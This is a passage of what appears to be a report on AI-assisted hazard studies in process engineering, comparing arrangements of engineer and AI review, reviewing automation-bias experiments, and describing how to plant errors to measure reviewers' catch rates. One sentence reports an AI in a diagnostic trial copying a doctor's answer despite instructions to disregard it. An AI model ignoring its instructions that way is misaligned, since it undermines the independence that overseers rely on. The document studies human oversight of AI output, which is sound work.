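If the mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. A reviewer who runs a draft twice and compares the results will therefore miss some errors, because the model is likely to repeat them. But the test does not give an error rate for ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and individual people got 90.8% of the original versions right.

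Results on real engineering drawings are more encouraging for reading than for design. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models 2,183 questions about civil infrastructure drawings, and the best model answered over 93% correctly. The wrong answer options typically attached a printed value to the wrong object, a mistake that is easy to overlook because the number does appear on the sheet. On 19 design tasks, the best model got only 48% of the changed values right. In one task, a slab widened from 325 to 350 centimetres, and the model had to work out what else changed, such as the number and length of the reinforcing bars.

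When a model reads a piping diagram, it can also fill gaps with what plants usually look like. Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, used Gemini 3.0 Pro to turn two such diagrams into lists of equipment and connections. The model was more accurate when one copy read the equipment labels and a second copy, without seeing the drawing, worked out the connections from those labels and general design rules. This works when a plant follows normal practice, but it could omit an unusual bypass, and unusual connections are among the things a HAZOP team most needs to find.

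### Siddique's five dimensions of competence

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions, which offer a way to predict where AI will be weak. The separator can illustrate these dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Question about the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The physics of the system and how failures spread through it | What happens to the pressure if the inlet valve fails open? |
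| Standards expertise | The applicable standards and approval procedures | Which standard sets the method for sizing the relief valve? |
| Operational experience | How systems fail in practice | How often do inlet valves of this type stick open? |
| Contextual understanding | How the setting changes the consequences of a failure | Do people regularly work beside the vessel? |
| Judgment | Risk estimates that improve as people see how earlier ones turned out | Is one trip enough protection? |

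Siddique argues that AI is weak in the last three dimensions and that giving it more documents will not fix this, because people develop these abilities over years of making predictions and living with the consequences. The paper does not score any AI model on any of the dimensions, and the numbers in its model of review arrangements are illustrative.

The results from Wu and colleagues fit the claim fairly well, since controllability requires judgment about a particular setting. But the separator questions suggest that missing information explains part of the gap. A maintenance database could show how often the valves stick, and a site plan and shift schedule could show who works near the vessel. An outside consultant without those records would also be guessing. Tools for supplying such information already exist. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes a chat system that lets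 a language model query a structured version of a plant's piping diagram.

Records help only if they are accurate. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework that checks an AI's advice to plant operators against a profile of the plant, warns that incomplete procedures or wrong entries in the profile can produce misleading verdicts. It also leaves tacit local knowledge to site-specific review. Comparing different kinds of record can also reveal errors. At Grangemouth, the diagrams still showed a trip that had been disconnected. If the refinery had kept logs of liquid levels and valve positions, they might have exposed the disconnection.

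An organisation can test how much of the gap comes from missing information by running the AI on past cases twice, first with the diagrams alone and then with maintenance history, incident reports and operating data as well. If the AI omits 40 known scenarios the first time and 15 the second, the extra records account for the difference of 25, and reviewers should concentrate on whatever the remaining 15 have in common. It is an open question whether more records would also improve a model's judgment, and examining its risk ratings is the way to find out.

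### Errors to expect in the separator draft

Until the organisation has its own test results, the published evidence suggests where to look first.

| Part of the draft | Error to expect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and connections | A real value attached to the wrong valve, or a typical connection that this plant lacks | Trace the inlet, outlet and relief lines on the current drawing |
| Causes | Nothing about how this site runs the vessel, such as a bypass that operators open at start-up | Go through start-up, shutdown and maintenance with an operator |
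| Relief valve as a safeguard | A capacity calculated for fire, applied to a failed inlet valve | Compare the 12 tonnes an hour it can release with the 40 coming in |
| Trip as a safeguard | A trip that appears on the diagram but no longer works | Find the latest test record |
| Risk rating | Too low or too high, with a convincing explanation | Rate the worst events again from the plant's own facts |
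| Actions | "None", or an instruction too vague to test | Ask what evidence would show that the action is complete |
| References | A standard that does not apply or does not exist | Look up the clause |

Tetteh and colleagues describe the faults in the last two rows, apart from "None", as familiar in AI safety-analysis tools. These faults are quick to check. The relief valve takes longer, but the engineer can give a current model the data sheet and the failure case, ask for the calculation, and confirm the result by hand. Calculation cannot show whether the trip still works, so if there is no recent test record, someone has to test it on the plant.

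## Choosing who analyses first, the engineer or the AI

When an engineer checks the separator draft row by row, the AI has done the first analysis. This order takes little effort, but an engineer who starts from a finished draft may not think of the hazards it leaves out. Siddique compares it with three other ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Flow of information | Cost | Typical failure |
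|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first review | The AI drafts the analysis and the engineer then checks it | Lowest, since the draft takes minutes | The engineer corrects the rows on the page and does not look for missing ones |
| Independent analysis | Engineers and AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst merges them | Highest: a full analysis by each engineer, plus the merge | Everyone relies on the same wrong drawing and misses the same hazard |
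| AI confined to clerical tasks | Engineers do all the analysis; the AI formats it, fills in templates and cross-checks it against standards | Close to a fully manual study | A clerical job turns into analysis, as when the AI fills an empty safeguards cell |
| Engineer-first analysis | The engineer completes an analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | A full manual analysis, plus time to consider the AI's additions | The AI follows the engineer's line of thought, or the engineer dismisses what it adds |

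In research on AI for safety analysis, the AI usually reviews first, according to Siddique. Some vendors claim that AI cuts certification effort by 60 to 80%, but savings on that scale are far from certain. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied an AI tool that comments on programmers' proposed changes. Changes took longer to close after the tool was introduced, perhaps because programmers were fixing what it found, and human reviewers did not write significantly fewer comments.

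### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI's draft narrows the reviewer's own search for hazards. The paper divides the effect into four mechanisms and gives each a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss.

- **Framing (0.8).** The draft suggests what kind of thing counts as a hazard. If the separator draft covers only steady running, hazards during maintenance come to mind less easily. The engineer can still think of 80% of the possible failures.
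- **Effort left for exploration (0.3).** Checking what is on the page has a clear end and shows progress, so it takes 70% of the effort. Only 30% goes into looking for what is missing.
- **Retention (0.7).** An engineer who spots a hazard that the AI did not list may doubt it and drop it. The engineer keeps 70% of such findings.
- **Time (0.6).** Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24.

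The product of the first three factors is 0.168, and the time factor reduces it to 0.1008. An engineer who would find 85% of all hazards working alone therefore finds only 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed (0.1008 × 0.85).

The full model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Share of hazards one engineer finds alone, with full time | 0.85 |
| A | Share of hazards the AI finds alone | 0.65 |
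| k | Number of engineers | 1 or 3 |
| α, β, η, γ | Framing, effort left for exploration, retention, time | 0.8, 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 |
| ρ | How strongly the analysts' misses go together | 0.3 |
| s | Chance that everyone misses a hazard when their misses do go together | 0.4 |
| ε | Chance that a clerical task strays into analysis | 0.03 |
| δ | Share of hazards affected when that happens | 0.5 |
| r | How far seeing the engineer's analysis narrows the AI's search | 0.3 |
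| a | Share of the AI's valid additions that the engineer accepts | 0.7 |

Each arrangement has its own formula for the share of hazards found. The last column applies it to 100 real hazards.

| Arrangement | Formula | Found |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first review, one engineer | A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − αβηγH)^k] | 68 |
| Independent analysis, three engineers | 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − A) | 88 |
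| AI confined to clerical tasks | H × (1 − εδ) | 84 |
| Engineer-first analysis | H + (1 − H) × a × (1 − r) × A | 90 |

In AI-first review, the AI finds 65 of 100 hazards and the engineer finds three more, or 8.6% of the remaining 35. In independent analysis, everyone misses 12 hazards because of shared blind spots (0.3 × 0.4), and three engineers and an AI together find almost all the rest. The engineer loses about one hazard to clerical slips (1.5% of 85).

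When the engineer analyses first, the engineer finds 85 hazards and misses 15. The AI would find 65% of those 15 on its own, but seeing the engineer's work cuts that to 45.5%, or 6.8 hazards. The engineer accepts 70% of these, which adds 4.8 hazards.

On these figures, the engineer does worse with the AI's draft (68) than with no AI at all (85). Siddique concludes that companies should choose the arrangement for each activity deliberately, because a better AI will not make up for a bad arrangement. But the values are illustrative, and Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The performance model also counts only the hazards found, so false entries and wrong severity ratings don't lower the score.

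### Recalculating the results

Some of the paper's comparisons change when its formulas are applied consistently, including how good the AI must be for AI-first review to find at least as many hazards as the engineer alone. Siddique gives this threshold as 0.74, but the paper's own formula, H × (1 − αβηγ) ÷ (1 − αβηγH), gives 0.764 ÷ 0.914, or about 0.84. At 0.74, the AI finds 74 of 100 hazards and the engineer adds two of the remaining 26, for a total of 76, well short of the 85 the engineer finds alone. An organisation whose AI finds 82% of known hazards would pass at 0.74 but narrowly fail at 0.84.

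The figure of 88 hazards for independent analysis is for three engineers and an AI, but it is compared with a figure for one engineer. Under the same formula, three engineers find 87.8 hazards without the AI and 87.9 with it, so the AI adds almost nothing to their total. One engineer and the AI find 84. AI-first review also improves with three reviewers, to about 73. With equal numbers of people, independent analysis still finds about 15 more hazards than AI-first review.

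It is less certain that independent analysis ranks below engineer-first analysis. An engineer and an AI can share blind spots in either arrangement, but the formula for independent analysis subtracts 12 hazards for them and the engineer-first formula subtracts none. Without that deduction, one engineer and the AI working independently would miss only 35% of the 15 hazards the engineer misses alone. They would find about 95 hazards, compared with 90 for engineer-first analysis.

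Time makes the largest difference. Siddique says that time pressure also affects engineer-first analysis, but leaves it out of the formula. If the engineer gets 85% of the time needed, the value Siddique suggests for independent analysis, the engineer finds 72.25 hazards (0.85 × 85). The AI's accepted additions recover 31.85% of the remaining 27.75, or 8.8. The total is 81, below the 85 that an unhurried engineer finds without AI. The gain from AI disappears once the engineer has less than about 92% of the time needed, a loss of just over three hours on a 40-hour study.

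In the next table, every arrangement has one engineer and the same share of the time needed. The deduction for shared blind spots in independent analysis still applies.

| Share of needed time | AI-first | Independent | Clerical only | Engineer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 84 | 84 | 90 |
| 85% | 69 | 81 | 71 | 81 |
| 60% | 68 | 76 | 50 | 67 |

AI-first review hardly changes because the engineer contributes little to it. At 60% of the time, engineer-first analysis is no better than AI-first review. The drop for engineer-first analysis is probably smaller in practice than in the model, which reduces the share of hazards found in proportion to time, because a hurried engineer would probably look at the worst hazards first. Even so, an organisation that switches to engineer-first analysis and keeps the shortened schedule should not expect the paper's result.

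AI-first review also does badly under much milder assumptions. To reach a total of 85 hazards, the reviewer would have to find 20 of the 35 that the AI missed, or 57%. That is about two-thirds of the rate the same engineer could achieve without seeing the draft.

### Experiments on the order of work

No published trial appears to have compared the four arrangements on hazard studies. The closest engineering evidence comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted faults. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the faults on average. Developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without AI.

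The developers kept 89% of the points GPT-4 raised, but seldom looked elsewhere. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 in the unaided reviews. They reported a larger number of minor issues, but not of serious ones. They also saved no time, as reviews took 56 minutes on average with GPT-4's help and 42 without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues recommend using the AI only after a manual review.

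These results allow a rough test of the competence shadow. If GPT-4 found 42 faults in 100 and the final review contained 50, the developers found 8 of the remaining 58, or 14%. Unaided, they found about half of all faults, so they kept roughly 28% of their ability. Siddique's values give 17% before time pressure. The estimate mixes an average with a median, and the faults GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. But 28% is far below the two-thirds that AI-first review would need to match the engineer alone. At 28% and with full time, the model gives 73 hazards, against 85 for the engineer alone.

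Later evidence supports this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents caught about 39% of the defects that no warning had flagged. Seeing an automated check fail on an earlier task did not improve the overall rate.

Starting without the AI also seems to help people think of more possibilities. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim. Half used GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas before opening it. The second group produced more ideas that were less similar to GPT-4's, but took 711 seconds on average instead of 575. The ideas did not have to be true, whereas an engineer has to find causes that could really occur.

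An earlier experiment tested whether thinking first protects people from wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people chose correctly:

- 49% of the time without any AI;
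- 8% of the time when they saw its suggestion and explanation at once;
- 27% of the time when the design encouraged them to think first.

One of the think-first designs made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and a third made them click to see it. The three did not differ significantly, so the benefit did not depend on committing first. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people in the think-first designs did no better than those who saw the suggestion at once.

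Such designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People may also dislike the extra effort. Participants in the meal experiment gave their lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred the AI to review first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

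Experts who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may also ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who committed first did slightly better than those who saw the AI's answers from the start when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%), and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). After seeing the AI's answers, those who committed first changed only 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Committing first did not make the task longer.

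The radiologists' 5% cannot simply replace the 70% acceptance rate in the engineer-first formula, because it includes disagreements in which the AI was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides a closer match. In that study, 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. When a physician's unaided answer was wrong and the model's advice was right, the physician adopted the advice 64.3% of the time. With that rate, the engineer-first total falls only from 90 to 89. If engineers accepted only 5% of valid additions, the AI would add almost nothing to the 85.

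The AI can also be biased towards the person's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 70 doctors and compares a sample of the AI's lists of possible diagnoses with the doctors' own. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first and pasted the answer into the system, but in only 3% when the AI went first. The AI sometimes copied from the doctor's answer despite instructions to disregard it.

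An AI asked what is missing from a list can also overlook omissions, because a reviewer has to think of an item before noticing that it is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which models checking an answer key caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times more often than omitted ones.

The engineer can solve both problems by writing an analysis first, while the AI analyses the same drawings in a separate session without seeing the engineer's work, and then comparing the two. This combines engineer-first and independent analysis, and takes little more effort than engineer-first analysis alone. It reduces r to zero in the engineer-first formula, which raises the total from 90 to 92.

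### When the AI should go first

The argument for having the AI analyse first is strongest when the AI is much better than the person checking it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty physicians, tested on 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. A person who is right so much less often has little to gain from working alone first, and may then reject the AI's better answer.

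Siddique's formulas show the same effect. If an AI finds 90 hazards in 100 and an engineer finds 50, AI-first review finds about 91 and engineer-first analysis about 72. Engineer-first analysis finds fewer because the engineer rejects some of the AI's valid additions and the AI partly follows the engineer's analysis. With the original engineer, who finds 85, AI-first review matches engineer-first analysis once the AI finds about 91.

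In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. The AI alone averaged 87%, so working with a doctor did not measurably improve its score. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25, and today's models are much stronger.

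Medical cases with an agreed diagnosis favour the AI more than a hazard study does. The doctors worked from written cases that contained the relevant history and test results. A HAZOP team has to find out which facts matter, and some of them, such as a disconnected trip, may not be in any document. A model that outperforms an engineer on relief valve calculations may still have less information than the engineer about how the site starts up its separator. An organisation therefore cannot say that the AI is better at a task until it has scored its engineers and the AI on the same past cases.

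If the AI does turn out to be much better, the engineer's review adds little. In the example with 90 and 50, it contributes about half a hazard in 100. AI-first review may still be the best arrangement, but nobody should then count the engineer's signature as a second safeguard against missed hazards.

### Choosing by task in the separator study

A workable rule is to let the AI go first if it has beaten the organisation's engineers on past cases of that task and someone can check its answer against evidence outside the AI's draft. If the task is to identify what could go wrong at a particular plant, the engineer should write first and the AI should work separately. Where a missed hazard could kill someone, a second engineer should also work independently if the organisation can afford it.

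| Task in the separator study | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating how much gas the relief valve can release | AI-first | An engineer can confirm the answer by hand from the data sheet |
| Listing what could overpressure the vessel, including at start-up | Independent | A missing cause leaves no trace in a draft |
| Judging whether one trip is enough protection | Engineer-first | A rating already on the page could sway the engineer |
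| Drafting rows with minor consequences | AI-first | A missed row costs little, and there are too many to write by hand |
| Numbering rows, formatting and cross-references | Clerical only | The AI adds no new causes or safeguards |

For the minor rows, the software can at least encourage the engineer to look beyond the draft. Tetteh and colleagues' hazard analysis tool instructs the model to prompt the engineer for additions, removals or changes after each part, and to list areas where the draft may be missing hazards.

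Suppose the engineer still has six hours, and 20 of the 180 rows describe events that could kill someone. Before opening the AI's draft, the engineer spends two hours with an operator listing how such events could happen and which safeguards would prevent them. The engineer then spends an hour comparing that list with the draft and two hours checking four safeguards in depth, starting with the relief valve. In the last hour, the engineer samples the other 160 rows, because there isn't time to check each one.

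If there are 20 ways for someone to be killed, an engineer who finds 85% of them lists 17, provided two hours is enough. An AI that finds 65% would find, on average, about two of the other three, so together they find about 19. In AI-first review with Siddique's values, the AI finds 13 and the reviewer adds fewer than one.

This calculation assumes that the engineer and the AI make unrelated mistakes. At Grangemouth, the same outdated diagram would have misled both. Many of the operators knew it was outdated, so an operator takes part in the first two hours.

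## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

An organisation may not know whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, even if it has chosen a sensible order of work for every part of a hazard study. Its records show the errors that reviewers corrected, but a row with a missed error looks the same as a correct one. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, somebody has to know in advance where some of them are.

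### Why reviewers miss errors

Besides missing an AI's omissions, a reviewer can accept a wrong entry, such as "None" in the separator draft's action column. Psychologists call this an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both kinds of error and concluded that attention plays a central part. People with several things to do give less attention to the task a machine is already doing. They may not look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or may look at it without taking it in.

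One engineer may never open the relief valve's data sheet. Another may open it and see a capacity of 12 tonnes an hour, but not connect that figure with the 40 tonnes an hour coming through the inlet valve. Requiring reviewers to open the data sheet would help only the first engineer, so the second lapse needs a different remedy.

Attention also suffers when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Those percentages do not carry over to reading a hazard study, which is a different task, but a reviewer will also see fewer errors as the AI improves.

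Effort also affects whether reviewers correct wrong outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. In the separator study, a reviewer can accept the relief valve as a safeguard in seconds, but checking it takes half an hour.

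### Experiments with wrong advice

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a trial with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. GPT-4 helped them on tasks within its competence. The researchers also set a business problem that they expected the model to get wrong, because the spreadsheet pointed to one answer and details in the interview notes pointed to another. Consultants who used GPT-4 on this problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without the model. An engineer whose piping diagram contradicts an operator's recollection faces a similar problem.

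Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
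|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each gap in the table includes the benefit of a right suggestion, so the table overstates the harm from a wrong one. But wrong advice can still be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

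Other experts have been harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of those the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but a larger share of those in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often the experts followed wrong advice, though their estimates appeared to end up further from the truth under pressure.

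Training in AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course was therefore not enough, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

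There appears to be no controlled experiment of this kind with practising engineers who review AI-drafted hazard studies or calculations, or with control room operators who act on a language model's advice. The nearest evidence is the code review study by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers did not find more of the planted faults with GPT-4's review as a starting point than without it.

Many of the experiments also don't test whether people notice omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, counted only cases in which people followed incorrect advice, and lists this as a limitation. This is a serious gap for hazard studies, because an AI's draft may have more missing scenarios than wrong rows.

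### When expertise protects

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller study, found a stronger effect. In it, 20 trainee radiologists judged written breast imaging cases, and the odds of being swayed were about a tenth as high for those at the higher level of training. The researchers want a larger study to confirm this.

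The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one explanation for the mixed results. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no knowledge of or stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias than the rest. Because these were different studies with different tasks, comparing them cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of motivation. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it.

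These findings are compatible if expertise protects people mainly by giving them their own evidence to check the AI's answer against. An engineer who has sized relief valves will probably doubt the draft's entry at once. The same engineer has no such evidence about the trip, but an operator with two years on the plant might know that it does not work. An organisation therefore should not assume that its most senior engineer is its best reviewer for every kind of error. It can test this by planting errors of each kind.

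### Planting the errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether the bag was a test.

An engineering organisation can take its errors from two places: the mistakes the AI made when it was tested on past cases, and the organisation's own incident files. An engineer who will not review the draft inserts them, and a second engineer confirms that each one is really wrong and that a reviewer could discover it from the drawings, records and people available. In the separator study, the planted errors might look like this:

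| Planted error | Type | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel's rating reads 16 bar instead of 10 | Wrong entry | Compare it with the vessel's data sheet |
| The relief valve's capacity reads 42 tonnes an hour instead of 12 | Wrong entry | Look up the valve's data sheet |
| The trip's last test date belongs to another trip | Wrong entry | Find the test record |
| The row on low liquid level, which lets gas into the next vessel, is gone | Omission | Work through each deviation without the draft |
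| The row on the bypass that operators open at start-up is gone | Omission | Ask an operator how the plant starts up |

Reviewers should get the same time, format and instructions during a test as in ordinary work. If they had two minutes a row last month and get ten during the test, the result does not show how well they catch errors in ordinary reviews. Reviewers can know that tests happen without knowing which drafts contain planted errors. Each draft should contain only a few of these errors. Twenty wrong entries in one 180-row draft would make reviewers suspicious, while two wrong entries and two deleted rows in each of ten drafts would be hard to tell from the AI's own mistakes.

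A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the fault. A margin note such as "Check relief valve" counts only if somebody then does the check and corrects the entry. The organisation should also record false rejections, which are correct rows that the reviewer marked as wrong. Before counting one, an engineer needs to confirm that the row was correct, because the reviewer may have found a genuine error. Recording which documents the reviewer opened also helps, because someone who never read a wrong suggestion has not caught it. In the trial with 44 physicians, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

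The greatest danger is that an inserted error reaches the plant. The engineer who inserted the errors keeps a list of them and restores the correct text after the review, including where the reviewer noticed an error but corrected it wrongly. A second person then compares the document with the saved original before anyone can issue it. Running the test on a copy that nobody can issue is safer, though reviewers may guess that the work is not real. The copy is still the better choice where an error left in the document could kill someone.

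### How much a result can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 (70%) of the 20 wrong entries across the ten drafts. A different set of 20 errors would probably have given a slightly different count, so 70% is only an estimate of the reviewer's true catch rate. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, a standard method for small samples, runs from about 48% to 85%. The test therefore cannot distinguish a reviewer who misses half of such errors from one who misses about one in seven.

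A perfect score also leaves the reviewer's miss rate uncertain. A reviewer who misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86^20). Catching all 20 therefore rules out miss rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but not a miss rate of 10%.

Testing with more errors gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers catch 56 of 80, the rate is again 70%, but the interval narrows to between 59% and 79%. An organisation can reach 80 by giving four reviewers 20 errors each and combining their results. The combined rate describes the review process rather than any one person, and if the reviewers' catch rates differ widely, it is less certain than the interval indicates.

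The deleted rows need a separate score. If the same reviewer notices 6 of the 20 omissions, the catch rate is 30%, with an interval of about 15% to 52%. The combined figure, 20 of 40, would hide that this reviewer finds most wrong entries but few missing hazards.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many of the AI's own errors remain. Suppose the reviewer corrects 77 real wrong entries in the ten drafts. If real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, those 77 are about 70% of the total, so the drafts contained about 110 and about 33 remain. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70% gives a range of 13 to 83 remaining errors. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, these estimates are too low.

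### Sensitivity and willingness to reject

A reviewer can raise the catch rate simply by rejecting more. Someone who rejects every row catches every wrong entry and is no use as a reviewer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, therefore measures two things. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a wrong entry from a correct one. The criterion is how much it takes before the person rejects something. (In medicine, "sensitivity" often means the catch rate alone.)

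Both are calculated from the catch rate, H, and the false rejection rate, F. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], where a higher value means more reluctance to reject

Suppose three reviewers each see the 20 planted wrong entries and 160 rows that the organisation has confirmed as correct.

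| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct rows rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| C | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 2.6 | 0.0 |

B catches four more errors than A by rejecting outputs more readily, but is no better at telling right from wrong. If each rejection takes half an hour to settle, A's false rejections take 8 hours and B's take 24. The extra catches may be worth the additional 16 hours if the errors could lead to a burst vessel, but may not be if they only affect row numbering.

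If a manager tells A to be more careful, A may start to perform like B. To match C, A needs something that makes wrong entries easier to recognise, such as practice at relief calculations or an operator to consult. These scores are rough because there were only 20 planted errors, but a large rise in false rejections suggests that a better catch rate has come from caution.

### How many errors remain after review

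A better AI can leave fewer uncaught errors even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80%, 20 errors remain. If a better AI makes 10 errors in the same number of outputs and reviewers catch 30%, 7 remain.

This comparison treats all errors as equally serious. A better AI might stop making simple mistakes and continue to make the dangerous ones. If each AI makes five severe errors, and reviewers catch severe errors at the same rate as others, the balance reverses:

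| In 1,000 outputs | Earlier AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Share caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 7 |
| Severe errors before review | 5 | 5 |
| Severe errors remaining, on average | 1 | 3.5 |

An AI with fewer errors after review can also be less safe if its errors affect several safeguards at once. Suppose an AI calculates the capacity of a relief valve and the setting of a trip. With the earlier AI, 2% of outputs are wrong after review. If its mistakes are unrelated, both safeguards are wrong in one case in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02). With the better AI, only 0.7% are wrong. But if every such error comes from misreading a drawing that both calculations use, both safeguards are wrong in about one case in 143, or about 17 times as often.

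The figure of 7 also depends on the AI's error rate staying at 1%. If the organisation starts using the AI on an unfamiliar kind of plant and the error rate returns to 10%, reviewers who catch 30% of errors will leave 70 in 1,000 outputs. The organisation may not notice the change, because reviewers who miss most errors give little warning that errors have become more common.

Reviewers can also add errors. Of 1,000 outputs from the better AI, 990 are correct. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of these, they introduce about 10 new errors. Together with the 7 they missed, that makes about 17, compared with 10 without review. Reviewers can avoid this by challenging doubtful entries and changing them only once they have the evidence, so that a false rejection wastes time but does no other harm.

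Studies commonly find that people can make a good system's results worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially where the AI was stronger. It also describes a radiology study in which AI predictions did not improve results on average because radiologists gave them too little weight, the opposite of automation bias.

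The average from those 106 experiments is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments predate today's language models, many used simple classifiers, and their results varied widely. About 98% of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. An organisation that wants to know whether review improves its own hazard studies has to score the AI's draft and the reviewed version against the same known answers.

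### Explanations, confidence displays and second reviewers

Organisations often add an explanation, a confidence score or another signature in the hope that reviewers will catch more wrong outputs. The evidence for explanations is mixed. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

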